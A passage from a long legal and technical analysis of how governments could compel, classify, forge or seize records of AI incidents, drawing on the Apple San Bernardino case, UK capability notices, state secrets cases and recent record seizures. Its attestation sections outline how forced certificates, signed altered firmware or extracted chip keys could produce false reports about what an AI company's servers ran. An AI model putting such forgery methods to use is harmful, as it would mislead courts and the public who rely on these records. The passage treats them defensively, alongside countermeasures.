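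Orenstein nevertheless ruled that the Act did not authorize the order. The government believed that courts could order anything Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein objected that Congress had considered but not adopted legislation that would have achieved the same result, so the order was not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". He found that all three of the *New York Telephone* factors favored Apple anyway.

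Neither case reached a ruling on appeal. The government appealed Orenstein's decision but told the court on April 22 that someone had provided the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. In California, the government asked for a delay the day before a hearing scheduled for March 22. A week later, the US Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* (2016) stated that the government had accessed Farook's data and no longer needed Apple's assistance. The US attorney credited help from a third party, according to DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016), and Pym canceled her order.

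This outcome undercut the government's claim that it had needed Apple. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that an outside company working with one FBI unit had been about 90% of the way to a solution, but that the FBI's own phone experts had not asked this unit for help until shortly before the government went to court. A company that receives a similar order should therefore press the government on what else it has tried.

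No appeals court has decided whether the All Writs Act lets a judge make a company write and sign new software, or whether the First Amendment forbids it. Pym's order is no longer in force, and Orenstein's ruling does not bind other judges.

### Secret notices in Britain and Australia

Britain has a specific law for such demands, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

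In February 2025 the press reported that Apple had received a notice over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups, on users' own devices. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that month. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, it remained available everywhere else.

Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. The Home Secretary wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret, but the two judges who considered her request rejected it (Singh and Johnson, 2025). Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes an August 2025 filing that said the notice covered iCloud users anywhere in the world. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October 2025 after the Home Office modified the order. The government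 then narrowed its demand to users in Britain, and *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Apple had returned to the tribunal.

On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that this ended almost two years of official refusal to acknowledge the notice. The judges concluded that confirmation would tell adversaries little new. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorized the briefings behind some of the press reports. The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

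Britain's notice to Apple concerns access to data, not false statements. But if Britain gave a similar notice to a company that signs firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, users might learn of it only through leaks. Apple's users at least had a clue, because a feature disappeared.

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, agencies can order a company to use an ability it already has, but only the attorney-general can order it to build a new one. The law covers foreign companies with users in Australia, and a person who reveals an order can go to prison for up to five years. No order may create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, but the law permits a weakness aimed at a particular person's device. The San Bernardino software would have tested that distinction, since the FBI described it as a tool for one phone and Apple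 described it as a danger to all iPhones. In the law's early years, agencies relied almost entirely on voluntary requests, so companies and courts have little experience with the compulsory powers.

### How an attestation works

Chip companies' attestation systems differ in detail, but the usual chain has five links:

1. **The key in the chip.** The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, or a secret from which the chip computes one. The design is supposed to keep the key from ever leaving the chip.
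2. **The manufacturer's certificate.** The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key, which identifies it as belonging to a genuine chip.
3. **The measurement.** As the machine starts, it hashes its firmware and then the programs it loads. On an AI company's server, these could include the program that runs the model and the file containing the model itself.
4. **The signed report.** The chip signs the hashes together with a random number from whoever is doing the checking, which prevents the machine's owner from passing off an old report as a new one.
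5. **The verifier.** The person or program checking the report traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, checks the chip's signature, and compares the hashes with those of known software.

A valid report shows what software was loaded but not what it did, so the company in the power-grid example would still need its activity logs. Attestations would help by showing that the program writing those logs was the normal version, not one that left out certain entries.

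### Where an ordered signature could produce a false report

An order aimed at the second link, the certificate, would be the most damaging. If a manufacturer certified a key that officials kept on an ordinary computer, the officials could sign any report they liked, and it would pass all of an outsider's checks. They could, for example, report that a server with a nonexistent chip had run an attack that never took place.

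An order to sign altered firmware would affect the measurement instead. The chip and its certificate would be genuine, but the firmware could supply the hash of one program while the machine ran another. Such an order would closely resemble the one in the San Bernardino case. Officials could ask for special firmware to inspect the AI company's machines, present this as help with a search warrant, and later misuse it to forge measurements. The attestation report usually includes the firmware's version, so a careful verifier might notice an unfamiliar one.

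Most people do not know which hash belongs to which program, so they rely on a list signed by a software developer. Officials could order the developer to list a harmless program's hash as that of an attack tool. Many people would also use an online service to check reports, and officials could order its operator to give a false answer. The operator would risk being caught, because anyone with the report and the manufacturer's public key could repeat the check.

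Officials with physical access to the machines might not need a signature from anyone. In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A government that had taken over a data center could do the same.

Otherwise, forging an attestation would take more cooperation than forging a log. Officials who took control of the grid company would have its signing keys but not the chip manufacturer's. They would need the manufacturer's help, and its engineers would know that they had certified a nonexistent chip or signed unusual firmware.

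### Forging new evidence and altering old evidence

Published hashes protect old attestations as they protect old logs, even from officials who have the manufacturer's key. But officials could produce a new report and backdate it to the night of the blackout. Neither the random number in a report nor the machine's clock prevents this, because a forger can reuse an old number and controls what the clock shows. A hash published that night is much better evidence of the date, and the forged report would not have one.

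A missing hash would not prove the forgery, because officials could say the company had hidden the machine. The company would be better protected if it had also committed to an inventory of all its chips, and if the manufacturer had published a dated list of every certificate it issued. A certificate first listed a week after the blackout could not belong to a chip already in service that night. Officials would then have to attribute the false report to a listed chip, for which the company might already have committed to a genuine report.

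### Whether a court could order a false statement

Apple did not want to sign the FBI's software, but its signature would have accurately shown that Apple had authorized the software. However, a certificate for a chip that does not exist is a false statement of fact, and American law gives much less support to orders to make false statements.

Cases allowing the government to compel statements generally depend on the statements being true. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), it let a state require doctors to give patients truthful, non-misleading information. In the Apple case, the government's own example of lawful compelled speech was a witness who has sworn to tell the truth. The All Writs Act would also be an awkward basis for ordering a false statement,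 because a forged attestation would mislead the courts the Act is meant to assist, whereas Pym's order helped carry out a search for real evidence.

Legal writing on compelled lies mostly concerns warrant canaries. Naomi Gilens, in *The NSA Has Not Been Here* (2015), argued that courts should treat an order to keep publishing a false canary as compelled speech. The government would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny, as it did when the Ninth Circuit upheld the gags on national security letters, but those gags only require silence. Australian law lets officials have a company help conceal a covert operation, but explicitly excludes false or misleading statements from that help.

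In *Certified Lies* (2011), Soghoian and Stamm warned that governments could compel the companies that vouch for websites' keys to issue false certificates, so that agents could impersonate a site and read its users' traffic. A judge might be more willing to approve deceiving one suspect than deceiving the whole public.

These legal protections help only if the judge knows that the statement is false. Officials seeking an order would describe the attack as real, perhaps citing secret evidence, and ask the company to certify what they had found. A chip manufacturer would not have the grid company's logs to contradict them. It could refuse to certify a chip it had never made, but it would have more trouble refusing to sign firmware that officials described as a search tool.

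### Defenses and their limits

One defense is a public log of all the firmware a manufacturer signs. Verifiers would reject any version whose hash was not in the log, so the manufacturer could not secretly sign a special version for officials. Apple introduced a similar system in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests. An iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attested software appears in a public log. But a log of hashes does not show what the software does. To find that out, outsiders need the code, and enough time and skill to find a few harmful lines in it. The log's operator could also be under orders to show some people a different version of the log.

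In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta and colleagues (2016) proposed a system that makes it harder to sign statements secretly. A device accepts a signed statement only if enough independent witnesses have also signed it. The witnesses' signatures combine into one compact signature that the device can check offline. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses could sign a statement in under two seconds, so the system need not delay an urgent security update.

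The witnesses confirm that they have seen and logged the statement and found no obvious error, but not that it is true. This would work fairly well for firmware, because a manufacturer releases few versions and experts can examine each one. It would work less well for certificates, because a witness who sees one more certificate among millions cannot tell whether its chip exists. Officials could still obtain the signature, but they would have to either let thousands of people see the result or silence many of them.

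A manufacturer could also divide its signing key among several organizations so that none of them could sign alone. A court could still order all of them to cooperate if they were within its reach, as it could with the approvers that Schneier's reader suggested for email. The arrangement could withstand such an order only if some of the organizations were abroad and understood what they were signing well enough to refuse.

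The same reasoning favors using chips from manufacturers in different countries. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which design most of the processors in AI data centers outside China, are all American. But many servers also contain a trusted platform module, a small security chip that signs measurements with its own key. European companies such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics make these modules. If verifiers required reports from both chips, an American order to certify a nonexistent processor would not be enough to deceive them.

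This would not stop false firmware, however, because a trusted platform module signs the hashes that the rest of the machine sends it. If the American manufacturer had signed firmware that sent a false hash, the European chip would add a genuine signature to that hash. The European manufacturer would also be subject to its own government, which might have similar powers and be willing to help Washington.

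## Classification, state secrets and other secrecy powers

A gag order can hide the fact that officials demanded a record. To hide the record itself, officials would usually try to classify it, but American classification rules mainly cover the government's own information. They don't initially cover a company's log of its own machines, though they may if the company was working for the government. In either case, officials can classify their own analysis of the log. Companies can also agree to stay silent, as two did in 2026 about weaknesses in encryption.

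### What officials may classify

The rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They still applied in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system. An official can classify information only on four conditions:

1. The official has the authority to classify, which comes from the president, either directly or through other senior officials.
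2. The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it in or for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, intelligence methods and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure.
4. The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security.

Evidence about an attack on the power grid would easily fit one of the categories, so an accused company would depend mainly on the second condition. The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, which rules out classifying a log to hide that an attack was staged. But the ban depends on the official's purpose, and a dishonest official could cite a real concern, such as weak points in a utility's network that the log reveals.

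People with authorized access to the information can challenge its classification within the agency, then appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. Appeals are slow, and ISOO reports that more than 1,200 are waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. The panel's rulings bind the whole government unless the president overrules them. The president can also change these rules without Congress, because they come from an executive order.

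### Which of a company's records the rules cover

The answer depends on who made the record and for whom.

| Record | Can officials classify it? | Can the company publish its own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the company's own tests or of a private customer's job | No | Yes, as far as classification is concerned |
| Copy of that log in a report to an agency | Perhaps, but only the agency's copy | Probably |
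| Officials' analysis of the log | Yes | No, if the company received it in confidence as classified information |
| Log of classified work under a government contract | Yes | No |
| Older logs, after officials take over the company | Open to dispute | The officials would decide |

The order defines "control" as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. A company could argue that no agency originated its log, so sending the government a copy does not give the government control. Officials would probably answer that they control whatever is in their files. Even if they are right about their copy, the company did not learn the contents of its own log from the government.

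A prosecution for publishing the original would therefore be weak. The main law against leaks, the Espionage Act of 1917, covers information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. But in *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aviation, because he had compiled them from information the government had never kept secret.

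Publishing the log gets harder once the company discusses it with officials. Suppose an NSA analyst tells the company that one address in a network trace belongs to a foreign spy agency. The trace is still the company's, but an engineer with a security clearance cannot repeat what the analyst said. Cleared staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for life, and some must submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without review, although the government did not claim the book contained classified information. A cautious employee might refuse to discuss the company's log, even though holding a clearance does not make the log classified.

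Government contracts are a bigger problem. A contractor that produces something it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If some of the grid company's machines were doing classified work on the night of the blackout, the company could not publish their logs, and officials could claim that the attack ran on those machines. The company would do better to keep classified work on separate hardware with no connection to its other machines, and to publish evidence of that separation in advance.

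### Restricted data and invention secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act is one of two laws that let the government impose secrecy on information it has never owned. The Act's "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Data can fall under this definition even if the government did not produce it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

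In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government claimed that the article contained restricted data, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, banned its publication. He thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting the press. In September a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

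An AI transcript could be restricted data if a model had worked out part of a weapon design in it, even during a private company's test, but an ordinary hacking log could not. Officials might falsely claim that a log contained weapons information, and few outsiders would have the clearance to check. The company could at least offer to remove the disputed passage and publish the rest. Congress has not passed a comparable "born secret" law for AI.

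Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office orders a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. An inventor who violates the order can face up to two years in prison. Orders last a year, but the office can renew them repeatedly, and about 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. Some bind private inventors who never took government money. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering a cipher device he had invented. The government lifted the order within months after protests.

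This law could reach AI incident records only indirectly, because companies don't seek patents on incident logs. For example, a company might apply for a patent on a new defense and receive a secrecy order covering technical details that also appear in its logs. The company can avoid that risk by not applying for the patent.

A law specific to the grid would matter more to the company in the example. Since 2015, federal energy officials have been able to designate information about critical parts of the electric system as protected, which exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. The law covers information that federal agencies generate or receive, so it would let officials withhold their copy of the log without giving them power over the original.

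### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the accident report and the statements of the surviving crew.

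The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The trial judge wanted to read the documents in private before deciding. When the government would not allow that, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000 in total.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which is still the main precedent on the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no degree of need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that a secret is at stake. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading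 the report. The widows later settled for $170,000.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found it through an internet search in 2000. The report described crew errors and a failure to install heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment.

The families returned to court, arguing that officials had deceived the judges. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case. It required proof of deliberate fraud and found that the Air Force's statements could be read as true, because officials might have meant that details of the B-29 itself were secret.

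That reading is possible, and courts have good reason not to reopen old settlements easily. But this standard does little to deter officials from making misleading claims of secrecy, because most technical records contain something sensitive. For example, a log that cleared an AI company of attacking the grid would probably contain details of security flaws or of a customer's network.

### The Gulf of Tonkin records

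Besides the accident report in *Reynolds*, the US government has withheld records showing that a reported attack never happened. On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. President Johnson ordered air strikes anyway. On August 7 Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia, with two senators and no House members voting against.

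Officials relied heavily on North Vietnamese messages that the NSA had intercepted. When senators reexamined the affair in 1968, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited the intercepts as proof of the second attack, but the public could not see them.

Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, later studied the intercepts for a classified article. He concluded that there had been no attack on August 4, and that NSA staff had left most of the relevant intercepts out of their reports to policymakers. One message they had presented as an order to attack was about salvaging boats damaged on August 2. Hanyok thought the staff had made an honest mistake and then covered it up, without political instructions. The NSA released his study and many of the original records in late 2005, 41 years after the event.

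The affair is a good model for the exaggerated AI incident described earlier, because the real attack on August 2 made the reported second attack easy to believe. It also shows how unconvincing a denial is without records. North Vietnam knew that its boats had not attacked on August 4, but few Americans would have taken its word against the Navy's. An AI company accused of a second attack after a real one would face much the same difficulty. Unlike North Vietnam, it might be able to publish logs that matched hashes it had released before the accusation.

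### Classified tests and an unpublished framework

In 2026 the US government began producing secret records about AI models before any incident occurred. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) called for classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize a licensing system.

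Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline but would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). One source told Axios that its definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making one. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

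The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) later supported this view, reporting that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that its reasons for keeping this hidden are not entirely clear.

It makes sense to keep some test materials secret, because a published hacking benchmark could give criminals ideas and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government produces these test results, so it can classify them without a dispute over who owns them. After a blackout, officials could announce that secret tests had shown the accused model was capable of the attack. This would make the accusation sound more plausible, though capability would not prove that the model had attacked anything.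 The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers, but a company that knew the real result might be unable to publish it.

### The December cryptography findings

AI companies' discoveries about encryption show how much the government can keep secret with their cooperation. VandeHei reports that, starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The discussions stayed secret for months.

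On December 2 the NSA publicly urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to replace older encryption faster, citing discoveries by AI companies but giving no details. The warning was separate from a theoretical attack on newer standards that Anthropic had published two days earlier, though many people could not tell. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery behind the NSA's warning was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

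On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements as a coordinated attempt to calm fears after a week of confusing warnings.

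Neither the companies nor the government has said whether officials classified the findings. Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the US government's account of it is presumably classified. But officials would have had trouble classifying the companies' notes, because the companies made the discoveries in their own tests. Officials did not need to classify the notes, because the companies agreed that publishing the methods would be dangerous. Withholding the methods seems sensible, but the same kind of cooperation would be harmful if officials used it to delay the release of a log that contradicted them.

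The British confirmation helped because a second government staked its reputation on the claim, but it was not fully independent, since the information came from the United States. British cryptographers could presumably check the mathematics themselves, whereas a foreign agency given a log of an AI incident could check only the copy it received.

The NSA may now want firmer control. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, describes proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. Two sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, though VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements. If they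 did, more of the people who read AI companies' most sensitive records would be under lifelong secrecy agreements, and officials could more easily argue that the research was produced for the government.

### What whistleblowers can do with classified records

An employee who leaks an unclassified log risks dismissal and a lawsuit, but leaking a classified one can be a crime, with up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act. American courts have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who gave journalists a report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison.

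The lawful route is through an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. This process can fail when the complaint concerns the president. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for about three weeks past the deadline, until public pressure forced its release. A complaint about an AI incident might have to go through Clayton, who also chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Most employees of AI companies could not use this procedure because they do not work for an intelligence agency.

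A member of Congress who obtains a classified record can make it public with less risk than other people. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for the reading. But someone must first give the member the record, and that person does not have this protection.

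Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, was at the Pentagon on the night of August 4, 1964, and read Herrick's cables as they arrived. He did not give documents to the press until 1971, and he later regretted waiting. Even a witness with convincing records may take years to decide to use them.

### What courts can do with classified evidence

The press has more protection than its sources. After *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, the government obtained a temporary ban, but the Supreme Court lifted it on June 30, 1971, 17 days after the first article appeared. The justices did not rule out prosecuting the newspaper afterwards. A journalist who already had the grid company's logs could therefore probably publish them without a court blocking publication, unless the government convinced a judge that the danger was as serious as in the *Progressive* case.

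Outsiders can also request the government's copy under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency can still classify a record after receiving a request for it, but the Obama administration's order requires the agency to consider each document separately, with the personal involvement of a senior official such as the agency head. A judge may read the record in private, though judges usually accept the agency's view of the danger of releasing it.

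In a civil case, the company's obstacle would be the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court but does not forbid people to publish what they lawfully hold. The privilege can apply even to well-known facts. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government prevent two former CIA contractors from giving evidence about a secret prison in Poland, although the press had reported on it for years. The contractors' knowledge came from government work, so a company with logs of its own private tests would be in a stronger position. But if the company sued to end an emergency takeover, the government might claim the privilege over evidence that its accusation was false, and the court might dismiss the case.

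A criminal trial would give the company a better chance. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Reynolds* that the government cannot prosecute someone while withholding evidence that might be important to the defense. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the judge decides in private which classified evidence the defendant needs, and the government may offer a summary in place of that evidence. If the judge finds the summary inadequate and the government still withholds the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charges. Officials who had staged an attack would therefore have good reason to take control of the company without charging anyone.

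## Seizure of records and pressure outside the courts

Officials can seize records without first charging anyone with a crime. To get a search warrant, they only need to convince a judge that a particular place probably contains evidence of a crime, and the owner of the place need not be a suspect. Officials can instead threaten the record holder's business, sometimes without going to a judge.

### How a warrant differs from a subpoena

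A company can contest a subpoena before complying, and it normally supplies copies. Officers bring a warrant with them when they come to carry it out, so they may remove the originals before the company can object.

Federal rules let officers remove whole computers, or copy everything on them, and look for the relevant files later. The officers must leave an inventory, but it can list the storage devices without describing their contents. Officers could take every server from the company in the power-grid example and leave a receipt for only the hardware. Unless the company had already published hashes of its logs, it would have trouble proving what the servers had held.

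After a search, the owner of seized property can ask a court to return it by filing a motion under Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Judges are reluctant to interfere with a criminal investigation, but they sometimes limit what officials can do with the material.

### The search of a reporter's home

At 6:05 a.m. on January 14, 2026, FBI agents began searching the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covers the federal government. They took her phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a recorder and an exercise watch. It was the first time the Justice Department had searched a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation, according to *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026). The suspect in the investigation was Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor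 with a top-secret clearance, and agents reportedly told Natanson that she was not a target.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) recounts how Magistrate Judge William Porter came to approve the search. He rejected the first drafts of the warrant, then signed a version limited to records that came from Perez-Lugones or related to him. But the agents took entire devices, which also held records of Natanson's dealings with almost 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 agencies. The *Post* offered to answer a subpoena if the government returned the devices, but the government refused. It wanted a "filter team" of its own officials to sort the files and pass the relevant ones to prosecutors. It also would not promise to ignore any evidence of unrelated crimes it found.

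On January 21, the *Post* and Natanson went to court, and the same day Porter ordered the government to preserve the files without reading them. On February 24, he declined to return everything, but he ruled that the court would search the devices itself and give back whatever the warrant did not cover. The government objected that a judge might not recognize classified passages and could return them by mistake.

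District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's plan on May 4, in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Porter had not yet carried out his search by then. Trenga pointed out that the government could give the court search terms, including confidential ones. He relied on a 2019 case in which the Fourth Circuit rejected a filter team for a law firm's files, fewer than 1% of which were relevant. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026), last updated on February 24, lists the devices as in custody.

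These rulings kept officials from reading Natanson's files but left her without them for months. The grid company, by contrast, would want people to read its logs. If the logs contradicted the officials' accusation, an order that kept everyone from reading them would help the officials, so the company would also need to ask for copies.

A holder that can object before handing anything over is better placed. In another leak investigation, a judge ordered LinkedIn to disclose 18 months of journalists' records (Kunzelman, 2026, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*). LinkedIn appealed, and on November 10, 2026, the Fourth Circuit called the order far too broad and told the judge to narrow it, but refused to cancel it altogether. No such appeal was possible before agents entered Natanson's home.

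### Who can use the Privacy Protection Act

Porter was annoyed that the government had not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 when it applied for the warrant, though he admitted that he had not known of the Act himself. Congress passed it after the Supreme Court ruled in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that police could use an ordinary warrant to search a newspaper's office.

The Act generally forbids officers investigating a crime to search for or seize materials from someone they reasonably believe intends to publish a newspaper, book, broadcast or something similar. They are supposed to use a subpoena instead. The Act gives the strongest protection to "work product", such as notes and drafts, which officers can take if its holder is a suspect or if immediate seizure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Other documents have less protection, and officers can also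 seize them to prevent their destruction.

An organization that evaluates AI models could probably claim this protection for its notes and draft reports. Porter wrote that the Act covers anyone engaged in communication that the First Amendment protects, not only professional journalists. In 1993 a federal court awarded Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games, about $51,000 under the Act because the Secret Service had seized computers containing a draft book. The evaluator's copies of an AI company's transcripts would probably count as other documents, which the Act protects less than the evaluator's own notes.

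An archive that held logs and rarely published would have a weaker claim. If it promised to release its logs only after a major accusation, officers might say they had no reason to think it intended to publish. The archive could reduce this risk by publishing regularly and stating its purpose prominently. The AI company could seldom use the Act, because it keeps logs to run its business and would usually be the suspect.

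Publishers do not normally become suspects under the Act by holding documents for a source, but they can if the documents contain national defense information. If officials classified an incident log, they might therefore treat an archive that kept a copy as a suspect. The Act also applies only to criminal investigations, so it would not stop officials from taking records during an emergency takeover.

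The usual remedy is a lawsuit for damages after the search, and the Act does not stop prosecutors from using what officers found. Trenga nevertheless concluded that the Act barred the government from searching the protected material on Natanson's devices. Another case may show how far the Act covers records held by outside companies. Tim Burke, a Florida journalist whom the government is prosecuting, sued under the Act on September 22, 2026 (Gosztola, 2026, *Journalist Under Prosecution Sues Government For Seizing His Work*). His suit concerns the government's secret search of months of emails, messages and files from his Google and Twitter accounts, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes in *DOJ's secret search of journalist's accounts omitted press law*.

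### Originals and copies in Fulton County

On January 28, 2026, the same day a judge signed the warrant, FBI agents took more than 600 boxes of 2020 election records from a warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia. The State Election Board had been seeking many of the same records by subpoena since 2024, and the Justice Department had filed a civil lawsuit for many of them in December 2025. Both cases stopped after the seizure because the county no longer had the records.

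In February the county complained that it could not answer accusations about the election because the FBI held the only set. It asked for a verified digital copy in the Fulton County Board of Elections' *Reply Brief Regarding Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026). In the board's earlier *Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026), it also sought the originals and a detailed account of what agents had taken and how they had handled it. The government agreed during mediation to supply scanned copies, and the county had them by a hearing on March 27.

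Judge J. P. Boulee let the FBI keep the originals on May 6. His reasoning is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order* (2026). Under the test in his circuit, a judge considers four things:

1. whether the government showed "callous disregard" for the owner's constitutional rights, which matters most;
2. whether the owner needs the property;
3. whether the owner would suffer irreparable harm without it;
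4. whether the owner has another adequate legal remedy.

The county lost on all four. Boulee thought the county's copies met most of its needs and told it to ask the FBI to replace any it could not read. The county had also undermined its own case. Its court clerk had once asked for permission to destroy the records, and its elections director had told agents they could make paper airplanes out of them.

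The county also argued that the investigation was a pretext for getting around the civil lawsuit. Boulee found that the timing did not support this claim, because an official had referred the matter to the FBI before the county's clerk asked the court to dismiss that lawsuit. He had earlier refused to make the government produce internal communications about using a warrant in response to delays. He was applying the usual rules on officials' evidence, but a company that suspected officials of staging an incident would face the same obstacle, because the proof of the officials' motives would be in their own files.

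Boulee left open the possibility that the county could recover the originals. He wrote that keeping them much longer than prosecutors needed them, without bringing charges, might amount to callous disregard.

The dispute has since moved to the copies. On November 24 a judge in Fulton County ordered the county to give digital copies to the State Election Board by the next afternoon, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Judge orders Fulton County to hand over 2020 election files* (2026). Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026) reports that a judge stepped in hours before the board was due to receive them unredacted. Prosecutors have had less success with a subpoena for information about the county's election workers. A judge canceled it in July, and the government is appealing, according to Law360's *Feds Turn To 11th Circ. In Battle For Ga. Election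 Workers' Info*.

An AI company could expect much the same treatment as the county. If it got copies of its logs, it would probably not get the servers back quickly. Copies might be enough for its defense, but they would come from the officials who had accused it. The company would need its earlier hashes to check that the officials had not altered or omitted anything.

A company should also store those hashes away from its servers. In the affidavit for the Fulton County warrant, an FBI agent reported that a witness considered missing hash files a sign of deliberate tampering. If a company's only hashes disappeared along with its equipment, officials could accuse it of the same thing.

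### The Guardian's drives

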